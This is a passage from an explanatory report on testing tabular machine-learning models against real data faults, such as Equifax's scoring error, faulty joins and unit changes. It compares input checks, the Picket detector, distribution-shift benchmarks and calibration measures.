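Neither the CFPB's findings on the fault nor the Pennsylvania settlement mentions any test of how the scoring models respond to wrong attributes, so it is unclear from them whether anyone had run one. Neither gives the fixed date or explains what prompted the investigation. The settlement requires Equifax to review code and testing before it releases changes likely to harm consumers' scores, but doesn't prescribe a particular test. According to Equifax's *Credit Score Coding Issue Fixed*, the company has added controls and monitoring.

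The CFPB found a second fault from March 2022, which duplicated disputed debt collection entries in 46,400 credit files. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November, so a model that read those files could have received wrong inputs for months after the correction.

### Matching faults to corruptions

Most common faults have a rough equivalent among the corruptions in laboratory tests.

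| Fault in use | Corruption that imitates it | How the real fault may differ |
|---|---|---|
| A join attaches results to the wrong patients | Within-column shuffling, with one permutation for all columns from that source | The wrong patient may be a neighbour in a sorted table |
| An export changes the column order | Column reordering | The header may stay behind when the values move |
| A sensor or data feed fails | Missing column | The system may send a placeholder or repeat the last reading |
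| A laboratory changes its units | Inconsistent feature: multiply the column by a constant | Only one of several laboratories may change |
| The current date stops advancing | Inconsistent features: recalculate all date-based columns from an earlier date | The error grows every day |
| Software duplicates entries in a file | Inconsistent feature: raise the counts in some rows | Particular kinds of people may be affected more often |

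The tests described so far imitate the Equifax fault poorly. The fault changed several features at once, and the wrong values were still plausible and consistent with each other. Adding independent noise to each date-based column would break that consistency. A better test would recalculate those columns for every test row from an earlier date, but this requires the original dates, which many public datasets do not include.

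### Checking names and order

The simplest check compares the column names at prediction with those from training. scikit-learn, a widely used open-source library, does this in three steps:

1. It stores the column names, in order, when a model learns from a table that has them.
2. It compares them with the names in each new table that the model receives.
3. It stops with an error if a name is missing, unfamiliar or out of place.

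This check catches the reordered columns in the earlier hospital example, which made the model flag every patient. Software can also use the stored names to put the columns back in order.

The check depends on the header. If the new data have no column names, scikit-learn can check only the number of columns, and it warns about the missing names instead of raising an error. If an export moves values to different columns but leaves the header unchanged, every name matches and the check passes. The check would also have missed the Equifax fault, which changed the attributes' values but not their names.

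### Checking values against a schema

A schema sets expectations for each column, such as its type, its permitted range or categories, and the share of values that may be missing. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck et al., 2019) describes a system at Google that proposes a schema from existing data, lets engineers edit it, and checks new batches against it.

Suppose the hospital's schema allows creatinine values from 0.2 to 20 and weights from 30 to 250. If the laboratory switches to micromoles per litre, patient A's creatinine changes from 0.8 to about 71, and the schema rejects it. If the scales switch from kilograms to pounds, the range of the four patients' weights changes from 58–95 to 128–209. The schema accepts these weights because they are all within the permitted range.

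A schema also catches placeholders such as −1 for age or 99999 for weight, and new spellings such as "smoker1". It can catch a failed feed only if it counts missing values before the software fills them in. After the software replaces every blank creatinine value with the training average, the column looks complete and every value is in range.

### Comparing distributions

A distribution check compares a batch of new rows with the training data. For a column of categories, Google's system uses the largest change in any category's share,

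d = max |p_i − q_i|,

where p_i is the share of category i in training and q_i its share in the new batch. If the shares of non-smokers, smokers and patients of unknown status change from 75%, 20% and 5% to 58%, 12% and 30%, the changes are 17, 8 and 25 percentage points, so d is 0.25. The system raises an alert if d exceeds a limit that the engineers set.

A limit on d has an advantage over a test of statistical significance, which becomes too sensitive in large batches. With a million new rows, a rise in the share of smokers from 20.0% to 20.2% is five standard errors but would hardly matter to any model.

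For a numerical column, the check can compare averages. In the example with pounds, the average weight rises from 72 to 159, so the check catches the unit change that the schema missed.

The same check might have missed the Equifax fault. Suppose the age of the oldest account has a standard deviation of 90 months, and the fault lowers it by 15 months. In a batch of 10,000 affected people, the standard error of the average is 0.9 months, so a 15-month drop is easy to detect. But if the batch covers all of a company's scores and the fault affects 12% of them, the average drops by 1.8 months, or two standard errors. A company with several servers or models therefore needs to check each one separately.

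This kind of check cannot detect within-column shuffling, because every column keeps the same values. Detecting it requires checking relationships between columns. For the four hospital patients, the correlation between age and creatinine is 0.97 in the clean table and −0.25 after the shuffle.

Correlations are less useful when only a few rows are wrong. If a faulty join affects 5% of rows at random, a correlation of 0.60 falls to about 0.57. In a batch of 512 patients, that change is about as large as the correlation's standard error, so the hospital could not tell it from chance.

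### Picket

Liu and colleagues question whether rule-based systems that check batches can also check individual rows as they arrive. A range rule can check a single row in principle, but comparing distributions requires many rows. Their system, Picket, checks whether the values within each row are consistent with each other.

PicketNet hides one feature at a time and predicts it from the others. It is a Transformer, like TabTransformer, but its attention has two streams. One relates the values in a row to each other, while the other learns which columns are generally relevant to which, regardless of their values. The reconstruction loss is the difference between the predicted and recorded values, so a creatinine of 2.4 in a healthy 34-year-old's record should produce a large loss.

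A large loss does not always mean a wrong prediction. Picket therefore adds a detector for each class that the main model can predict, and trains it as follows:

1. Take clean rows that the main model classifies correctly.
2. Add artificial noise to copies of them and run the main model again.
3. Separate the copies that the model now misclassifies, the "victim samples", from those it still gets right.
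4. Train a logistic regression to distinguish the victim samples from all the other rows, using each row's features and its reconstruction losses.

At deployment, the main model makes a prediction, and the detector for the predicted class decides whether to flag the row.

The table gives F1 scores for detecting victim samples when the main model is a neural network. Random noise includes errors with a standard deviation three times that of the column. Systematic noise shifts numbers by a fixed amount and changes categories by a fixed rule. The comparison detector uses the same method but is given only the features, not the reconstruction losses.

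| Dataset | Random noise, features only | Random noise, Picket | Systematic noise, features only | Systematic noise, Picket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.713 | 0.763 | 0.676 | 0.603 |
| Adult (census records) | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.811 | 0.834 |
| Restaurant | 0.761 | 0.820 | 0.763 | 0.813 |
| Marketing | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.804 | 0.812 |
| Titanic | 0.839 | 0.848 | 0.811 | 0.816 |

Reconstruction improves the score in nine of the ten comparisons, but usually by less than 0.06. The detector can apparently recognise most of these errors from the features alone, perhaps because many of the values are extreme. The gain is much larger for simulated everyday errors, a mix of unit changes, typing errors and hidden missing values. With these errors, reconstruction raises F1 on Titanic from 0.610 to 0.821.

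A useful baseline for these scores is the F1 from flagging every row, which is 0.667 if half of the test rows are victim samples, as in the detector's training set. Several competing methods score almost exactly that, and Picket scores lower on the Wine dataset with systematic noise.

Real faults are also much rarer than in this test. Suppose a detector with an F1 of 0.84 catches 84% of victim samples and wrongly flags 16% of other rows. If one row in a hundred is a victim sample, among 10,000 patients it correctly flags 84 and wrongly flags 1,584. Staff would check about 20 records for each victim sample they found. The false alarm rate may be lower for clean rows, because the rows that Picket should pass can include corrupted ones that the model still classifies correctly.

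Liu and colleagues also trained the detectors on the same kind of noise used in the test. This worked no better than their usual mixture of artificial errors for systematic noise on Adult, but it raised F1 by about 0.03 to 0.05 for deliberate attacks on Wine. Picket therefore doesn't seem to require predicting the exact fault in advance, at least for the kinds of noise tested, which did not include column shuffling.

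A simple calculation suggests that reconstruction could detect a shuffled column more easily when the other features predict it well. Suppose a feature has variance 1 and correlation r with its best linear prediction from the other features. On clean rows, the average squared reconstruction loss is 1 − r². Shuffling makes the value unrelated to the prediction, which raises the loss to 1 + r².

| Correlation r | Loss on clean rows | Loss after shuffling | Ratio |
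|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.81 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.1 |

Reconstructing a column from the others reveals that it has been shuffled if the others predict it well, but not if it is nearly independent of them. Unfortunately, the model is also least able to use the remaining features to make up for the loss of a nearly independent column.

### Comparing with the source

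If a join gives the model another patient's complete and correct record, the values are consistent with each other, so no check on the features alone can detect the error. The hospital has to compare the row with the source record for the intended patient.

Breck and colleagues include a check that matches training and serving rows by an identifier and compares each feature. It works only if the two copies come through different pipelines, because copies from the same faulty join will contain the same error and match.

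Equifax's analysis after its fault was also a comparison of this kind. An engineer could make a similar comparison before releasing new code by running a sample of recent requests through both the old and new versions. Even if the change affected only 12% of requests, a random sample of 50 would include at least one affected request 99.8% of the time.

The table shows which checks would catch which faults. The entries for reconstruction are mostly inferences, because Liu and colleagues did not test Picket on most of these faults.

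| Fault | Names and order | Schema | Single-column distribution | Reconstruction | Comparison with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns and header reordered | Yes | Only if it checks order | No, if it matches columns by name | No, if it matches columns by name | No, if it matches columns by name |
| Values moved under the wrong header | No | If values leave their range | Usually | Probably | Yes |
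| Column left blank | No | Yes, before imputation | Yes, before imputation | Depends on the fill value | Yes |
| Unit changed | No | If values leave their range | Yes, if enough rows change | If other columns predict it | Yes, if the source keeps the old unit |
| One column from the wrong patient | No | No | No | If other columns predict it | Yes |
| All columns from the wrong patient | No | No | No | No | Yes |
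| Date stops advancing | No | Probably not | If the shift is large enough | Probably not | Yes, if calculated separately |

Reconstruction would probably miss the stopped date because all the date-based features shift together. If every account appears 15 months younger, the ages of a person's accounts are still consistent with each other.

### Faults that a robust model hides

People often discover a data fault because the model's output looks wrong. A model whose performance drops only slightly on faulty data produces fewer strange outputs, so the fault may go unnoticed for longer.

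Suppose two hospitals each see 100 patients a day and have the same faulty join. The first hospital's model makes 12 additional errors a day, and staff notice after two days, for a total of 24. The second hospital's model is more robust and makes only three a day, but nobody notices for 60 days, for a total of 180. A degradation curve would favour the second model because the curve measures the damage per prediction, not the time until someone repairs the data.

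The Equifax fault had some of these features. According to the company, most scores did not shift at all, and the wrong ones still looked like ordinary credit scores. Equifax took five days to begin an investigation and another 17 to correct the fault completely. If the fault had given every applicant the same score, lenders would probably have complained on the first day.

Liu and colleagues used Food, a table of 3,000 rows in which people found real errors by hand in 30.3% of the rows. These errors had no significant effect on the models, and there were too few victim samples to test Picket's detectors. Someone watching only prediction accuracy would have little reason to suspect that almost a third of the rows were faulty. The same errors could affect a later model much more if it relied on different columns.

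A hospital with a robust model should depend less on noticing odd predictions. This is not a reason to choose a fragile model, since checks on the inputs work equally well with either.

How strict a check should be depends on the fault. Blocking predictions makes sense when columns are out of order, because the results would be worthless and the repair takes minutes. A rise in patients' average age deserves only a warning, since the hospital may have opened a ward for the elderly.

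## Whether scores on artificial corruption predict performance under real change

Input checks stop some faults, and the rest reach the model. How much those faults reduce its performance overall depends on how often each one occurs and how much damage it does, but a degradation curve measures only the damage.

### Weighting faults by frequency

Let p_f be the share of predictions that fault f affects, and L_f the average loss in accuracy on those predictions. The expected loss in use is

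Σ p_f L_f, summed over all faults.

A corruption test estimates L_f but not how often each fault occurs. Those frequencies have to come from another source, such as a hospital's records of past faults, and they can change which of two models is the better choice. The table gives losses in percentage points.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when a column is shuffled | 2 | 8 |
| Loss when a column is missing | 20 | 8 |
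| Average if both faults are equally common | 11 | 8 |
| Average if 90% of faults are shuffles | 3.8 | 8 |

Model A is the better choice if shuffles make up more than two-thirds of the faults. Reporting a plain average over a benchmark's corruptions treats them all as equally common.

Records of past faults may not show which model will do better. If nine of a hospital's ten recorded incidents were shuffles, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 55% to nearly 100%, which includes two-thirds, the share at which the models tie. The hospital also needs to count affected predictions instead of incidents. If each shuffle affected 100 predictions and the one missing column affected 2,100, shuffles account for only 30% of the faulty predictions. Model A then loses 14.6 points on average, and model B still loses 8.

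Rare faults matter less than small differences in clean accuracy. If 1% of predictions are made on faulty inputs and 90% of those faults are shuffles, model A loses 0.038 points of accuracy over all predictions and model B loses 0.08. Model B would make up the difference if its clean accuracy were 0.042 points higher.

Severity levels also need to be weighted by how often they occur. In Zhao and Welsch's heart disease results, logistic regression lost 0.041 of AUROC with 25% of cells missing and 0.102 with 50% missing. If a clinic were missing a quarter of its values every day, the model would lose an average of 0.041. If the clinic were instead missing half its values every other day and none in between, the model would lose an average of 0.051, even though the same number of values would be missing overall.

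Even if the frequency of each fault were known exactly, the sum would cover only the faults that someone thought to test. It probably would not have included the date that stopped updating at Equifax. The estimated losses may also be wrong, because random shuffling produces impossible rows that a real fault might not. One way to judge the tests is to check whether models that do well on artificial corruption also do well when real data change.

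### Changes between groups of people

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 binary classification tasks. In each task, the training and test rows come from different groups, such as patients admitted to hospital by different routes. Some of the tasks use the HELOC, voting and childhood lead data from the adaptation experiments.

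The methods include boosted trees, neural networks for tabular data and ten methods designed to withstand shifts. Gardner and colleagues tuned each one using validation rows from the training groups only. The table shows how far accuracy fell for the best tuned boosted-tree model on six of the tasks.

| Prediction | Difference between training and test groups | Fall in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
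| Whether a student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| Whether a borrower repays a home equity loan (HELOC) | External estimate of risk | 22.6 |
| Whether a person on a low income has public health insurance | Disability | 14.5 |
| Whether a college has a low completion rate | Type of institution | 11.2 |
| Whether a diabetic patient returns to hospital | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| Whether a worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

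The median fall over all 15 tasks is 5.1 points. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks where strong models had a statistically significant gap, so this figure is not an estimate of the usual fall on a new population.

Accuracy before the shift and accuracy after it have a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and methods. Some of this correlation arises because some tasks are easier than others, so it is weaker evidence than it seems for choosing the model with the best accuracy before the shift. Suppose two models score 90% and 92% on an easy task before a shift, and 88% and 86% after it. On a hard task, they score 60% and 62% before, and 58% and 56% after. The model that was better before the shift is worse after it on both tasks, yet the correlation over the four pairs of scores is 0.99.

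*Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data*, Gardner's 2024 dissertation, reports a more useful correlation, calculated after averaging each method's scores over the tasks to remove the differences between tasks. It is 0.96 on the ten tasks with several training groups and 0.83 on the other five. A few weak methods could account for much of the correlation, but the result still favours the simple rule. No method consistently beat XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost after the shift. Methods designed for robustness tended to have smaller gaps because they did worse before the shift rather than better after it.

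The size of the fall also depends on how much the label frequencies change. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of the patients who do not return to hospital and 60% of those who do. Its accuracy falls from 91.5% when 10% of patients return to 81% when 40% return, although it is no worse at judging either kind of patient. In TableShift, the four tasks with the largest changes in label frequency also have the largest falls in accuracy (the first four in the table). Accuracy before the shift and the change in label frequency together explain more than 99% of the variance in accuracy after the shift. However, each task has only one value for the change in label frequency, so the evidence for its role in this fit comes from only 15 tasks.

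In TableShift, lost accuracy was most closely associated with changes in the label distribution. A corruption test alters only the features, so it cannot show how a model performs under such changes.

### Changes over time

To study gradual change, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) assembled eight industrial datasets in *TabReD*. The datasets have between 103 and 986 features and cover tasks such as predicting loan defaults, delivery times and temperatures. Four come from public competitions and four from the working systems of a large technology company. The researchers trained models on the oldest rows and tested them on the newest.

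Academic studies usually split rows at random rather than by time. The model can then be trained on rows from the same afternoon as a test row, which never happens in deployment. Rubachev and colleagues examined 100 datasets from academic benchmarks and found 53 that may have drifted over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to test for it.

They ran several methods on the same eight datasets with each type of split to measure its effect. The table gives each method's average improvement over an ordinary multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

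| Method | Random split | Split by time |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 2.02% | 0.91% |
| Several MLPs with learned embeddings for numbers, averaged | 0.96% | 1.28% |
| TabR, which looks up similar training rows | 0.60% | −2.78% |
| One MLP with learned embeddings for numbers | 0.47% | 0.61% |
| Several ordinary MLPs, averaged | 0.28% | 0.67% |
| MLP that also learns to reconstruct altered rows | −0.47% | −1.98% |

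XGBoost loses more than half of its lead, and TabR falls from third place to last. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that looking up old rows helps less once conditions have changed. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because most of TabR's change comes from the weather dataset. When the researchers kept only the 20 most important features, TabR beat the MLP by 1.09% even with a split by time, so the large number of features seems to be part of the problem.

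ModernNCA, which also compares each row with similar training rows, fell from first place to last in TabFSBench. It went from 1.80% better than the MLP on an academic benchmark to 1.05% worse on TabReD. This weakly suggests that artificial and real tests can agree, but ModernNCA is only one model, and the two falls may have different causes.

TableShift tests models on different groups of people, and TabReD tests them as conditions slowly change. Neither isolates the effect of a sudden fault in a feature, such as a failed join or a new unit of measurement. Their real records probably already contain some of these errors, but the benchmarks do not mark them. A model could do well on both benchmarks and still fail after a laboratory changes its units, or do poorly on both and handle that change well. Testing whether shuffling scores predict losses from real faults would require running the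 same models on shuffled columns and on records from several documented incidents.

### The dispute over image benchmarks

Image researchers have tested more directly whether scores on artificial corruption predict performance under real change, because they have both artificial corruptions and new photographs for the same classes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

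They first separated robustness from ordinary accuracy. If A₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test images and A₂ its accuracy on changed ones, its "effective robustness" is

A₂ − β(A₁),

where β(A₁) is the accuracy on changed images that one would expect from a standard model with the same A₁. Taori and colleagues estimated β from 78 models without any special training for robustness. For example, if such models with a standard accuracy of 80% typically score 68% on the changed images, a model that scores 80% and 70% has an effective robustness of 2 points. This measure avoids the problem in early ImageNet-C results, where better recognition of clean images looked like robustness.

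The researchers then tested whether models that were more robust to artificial corruption were also more robust on ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set. The correlation was 0.24, so robustness to corruption explained about 6% of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and blur, were better predictors than others, but training models on them did little to make the models robust to the new photographs.

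Taori and colleagues concluded that averaging many artificial corruptions does not give a comprehensive measure of robustness. Their conclusion is supported by the fact that the average does not weight corruptions by how often they occur in real use. The correlation was also low because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varied little between models. Most models had an effective robustness close to zero, and the leading high-accuracy models exceeded expectations by only about one to two points.

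Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the general claim with four new datasets:

- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Training on two kinds of artificially distorted photographs lowered a ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs barely changed.
- Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 photographs that are naturally out of focus or blurred. Every method that helped with ImageNet-C also helped here.
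- StreetView StoreFronts tests models trained on North American shops on shops in France. The error rate roughly doubled, from 27.2% to 56.7%, and the best of the distortion methods reduced it only to 55.4%.
- DeepFashion Remixed changes the size, visibility and viewpoint of clothes. No method helped by more than its improvement on ordinary images would predict.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the first two results a "resounding validation" of artificial benchmarks, but they also conclude that no method helped consistently across all the changes.

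The two sides disagree less than their summaries suggest. Taori and colleagues later analysed ImageNet-R and credited the same training with 11.2 points of effective robustness. Simulated blur predicts performance on real blur because the two damage an image in similar ways, but neither blur nor noise resembles the change a model faces when it is tested on French shopfronts. For a hospital, this suggests that shuffling tests are more likely to predict drops in performance from faulty joins than from a new population of patients. No table experiment described here has confirmed even that shuffling tests predict the drops from faulty joins.

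### Clean accuracy as a rival predictor

A corruption test is useful for choosing between models only if it adds information beyond their clean scores. Kalita and Singh (2026) examined a related question with image classifiers in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* Their Decision Consistency Framework makes six slight changes to each test image, such as rotating it by two degrees. It records how often the predicted class stays the same and how much the model's confidence changes, then combines the two into a consistency score.

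Among 13 models, accuracy on clean images predicted the ranking on held-out kinds of corruption almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. The consistency score added almost nothing once Kalita and Singh accounted for clean accuracy. This shows that an extra robustness score may contribute little to a ranking, but all the corruptions were artificial, so the result does not show that clean accuracy predicts performance under real change.

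The result may not carry over to severe faults in tables. In TabFSBench, models' scores on clean data predicted their ranking well when few features were missing, but hardly at all for classification when most features were missing.

Kalita and Singh also tested whether consistency could identify individual wrong predictions. On clean images it did worse than the model's own confidence. For convolutional networks with only the last layer retrained, the AUROC was 0.819 with consistency and 0.876 with confidence, and consistency took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

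A short argument explains why. Let γ be the gap between the model's scores for its two highest-scoring classes, and let Δ be the list of changes in the scores after a slight change to the image. The prediction can switch only if a rival class gains at least γ on the winner. The most that any rival can gain is the sum of the two largest possible movements, which is never more than √2 times the length of Δ. A switch therefore requires

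γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖.

If the gap γ is 2, for example, Δ must have a length of at least 1.41 to switch the prediction. On clean images, the length of Δ was about the same for right and wrong predictions with similar gaps. Whether a prediction switched therefore depended mostly on γ, which can be measured without altering the image.

Noise was an exception, because it made the models confident in wrong answers. Kalita and Singh fitted a detector that combined confidence with consistency and compared it with one that used confidence alone. Under noise, the gain from adding consistency depended on the examples used to fit the detector.

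| Examples used to fit the detector | Gain in AUROC under noise |
|---|---|
| The same type of noise | 0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other types of noise | 0.067 |
| Other corruptions, but no noise | 0.002 |
| Clean images | 0.009 |

The detector improved on confidence alone only when it had learned from labelled examples of similar noise. For blur, a detector fitted on other families of corruption did 0.046 worse than confidence alone. A hospital that tunes an error detector on shuffled columns should therefore not expect it to work after a change of units.

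### Confident errors

Two models can have the same accuracy on corrupted rows but pose very different risks. Suppose each is right about 800 of 1,000 patients, and a doctor reviews every prediction with confidence below 80%.

| | Cautious model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Confidence | 90% for 600 patients, 65% for 400 | 98% for all 1,000 |
| Patients sent for review | 400 | 0 |
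| Errors among those patients | 140 | 0 |
| Errors that nobody reviews | 60 | 200 |

The cautious model is right about 540 of the 600 patients for whom its confidence is 90%, and 260 of the 400 for whom it is 65%. Its confidence matches its accuracy, so it is well calibrated. The usual summary of calibration, the expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and calculates

Σ (n_b / n) |a_b − c_b|,

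where n_b of the n predictions fall in group b, a_b is their accuracy and c_b their average confidence. It is 0 for the cautious model and 0.18 for the overconfident one.

Corruption can make a model overconfident. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, average confidence under noise exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. A review threshold chosen on clean data would let many of those errors through. AUROC can miss this overconfidence completely because it depends only on the order of the predictions.

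A well-calibrated model can still be useless. If 10% of patients return to hospital and a model gives every patient a 10% risk, its calibration error is zero, but its predictions don't show which patients are more likely to return. A second measure, the risk-coverage curve, shows the error rate among a model's most confident 10% of predictions, its most confident 20%, and so on. In the earlier example, the cautious model's error rate is 10% for its most confident 600 predictions and rises to 20% for all of them. The overconfident model's confidence is unrelated to whether its predictions are correct, so its expected error rate is 20% throughout.

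Plotting both measures alongside accuracy at each severity would show when a model starts to make errors that its users cannot recognise. Kalita and Singh's results also suggest a way to catch some of these errors. Under noise, the best single test was to blur the image and see whether the prediction changed, probably because blurring removes some of the noise. It reached an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.753 for the gap between the top two classes. A version for tables could replace each value with an estimate from the rest of the row and compare the predictions before and after, but it would need testing on real faults.

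### Harm to small groups

An average also hides damage that affects few people. If a fault affects one clinic with 5% of a hospital's patients and lowers accuracy there from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 88%. A minor fault that lowers accuracy by two points for every patient group has the same effect on the average.

Kalita and Singh produced a similar pattern by removing most of the training images for two of ten classes, birds and cats. The test set still had equal numbers of each class.

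| Share of bird and cat images kept | Overall accuracy | Share of birds and cats recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.3% | 77% |
| 10% | 82.1% | 48% |
| 2% | 74.9% | 9% |

With 2% of the images left, the network's accuracy on the other eight classes was about 91%, slightly higher than before, so the entire loss came from the two rare classes. The wrong answers were also stable. Slight changes to the bird and cat images left the prediction unchanged 82% of the time, so a consistency test gave little warning of the errors.

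Reporting results for each class reveals this kind of failure. For groups of people, the corresponding measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. Gardner compared it with overall accuracy on eight tabular datasets. Boosted trees had about the same worst-group accuracy as methods designed to improve it, and sometimes had better overall accuracy.

The choice of measure mattered more for the specialised methods. Averaging the loss over the rows with the largest losses is an alternative to worst-group accuracy that does not require defining groups. Trees that scored best on this measure also tended to have good worst-group accuracy, but for two of the specialised methods, choosing a model by this measure instead of overall accuracy significantly lowered worst-group accuracy. A good score on one measure of robustness therefore does not guarantee a good score on another,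 even without corruption.

Corrupting values at random can also hide harm to particular groups. If only one clinic uses a laboratory that changes its units, the fault affects only that clinic's patients. Spreading the same number of wrong values at random over the whole test set would instead produce a small loss in performance for every group. Corrupting one clinic's rows at a time would show which clinics' patients the model misjudges when their laboratory values are wrong.

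Accuracy measured on small groups is noisy. If a hospital has 20 groups of 50 patients and the model's true accuracy is 90% in every group, the lowest observed accuracy will be about 81.5% on average. An investigator can reduce this problem by choosing the groups in advance and comparing clean and corrupted predictions for the same patients.
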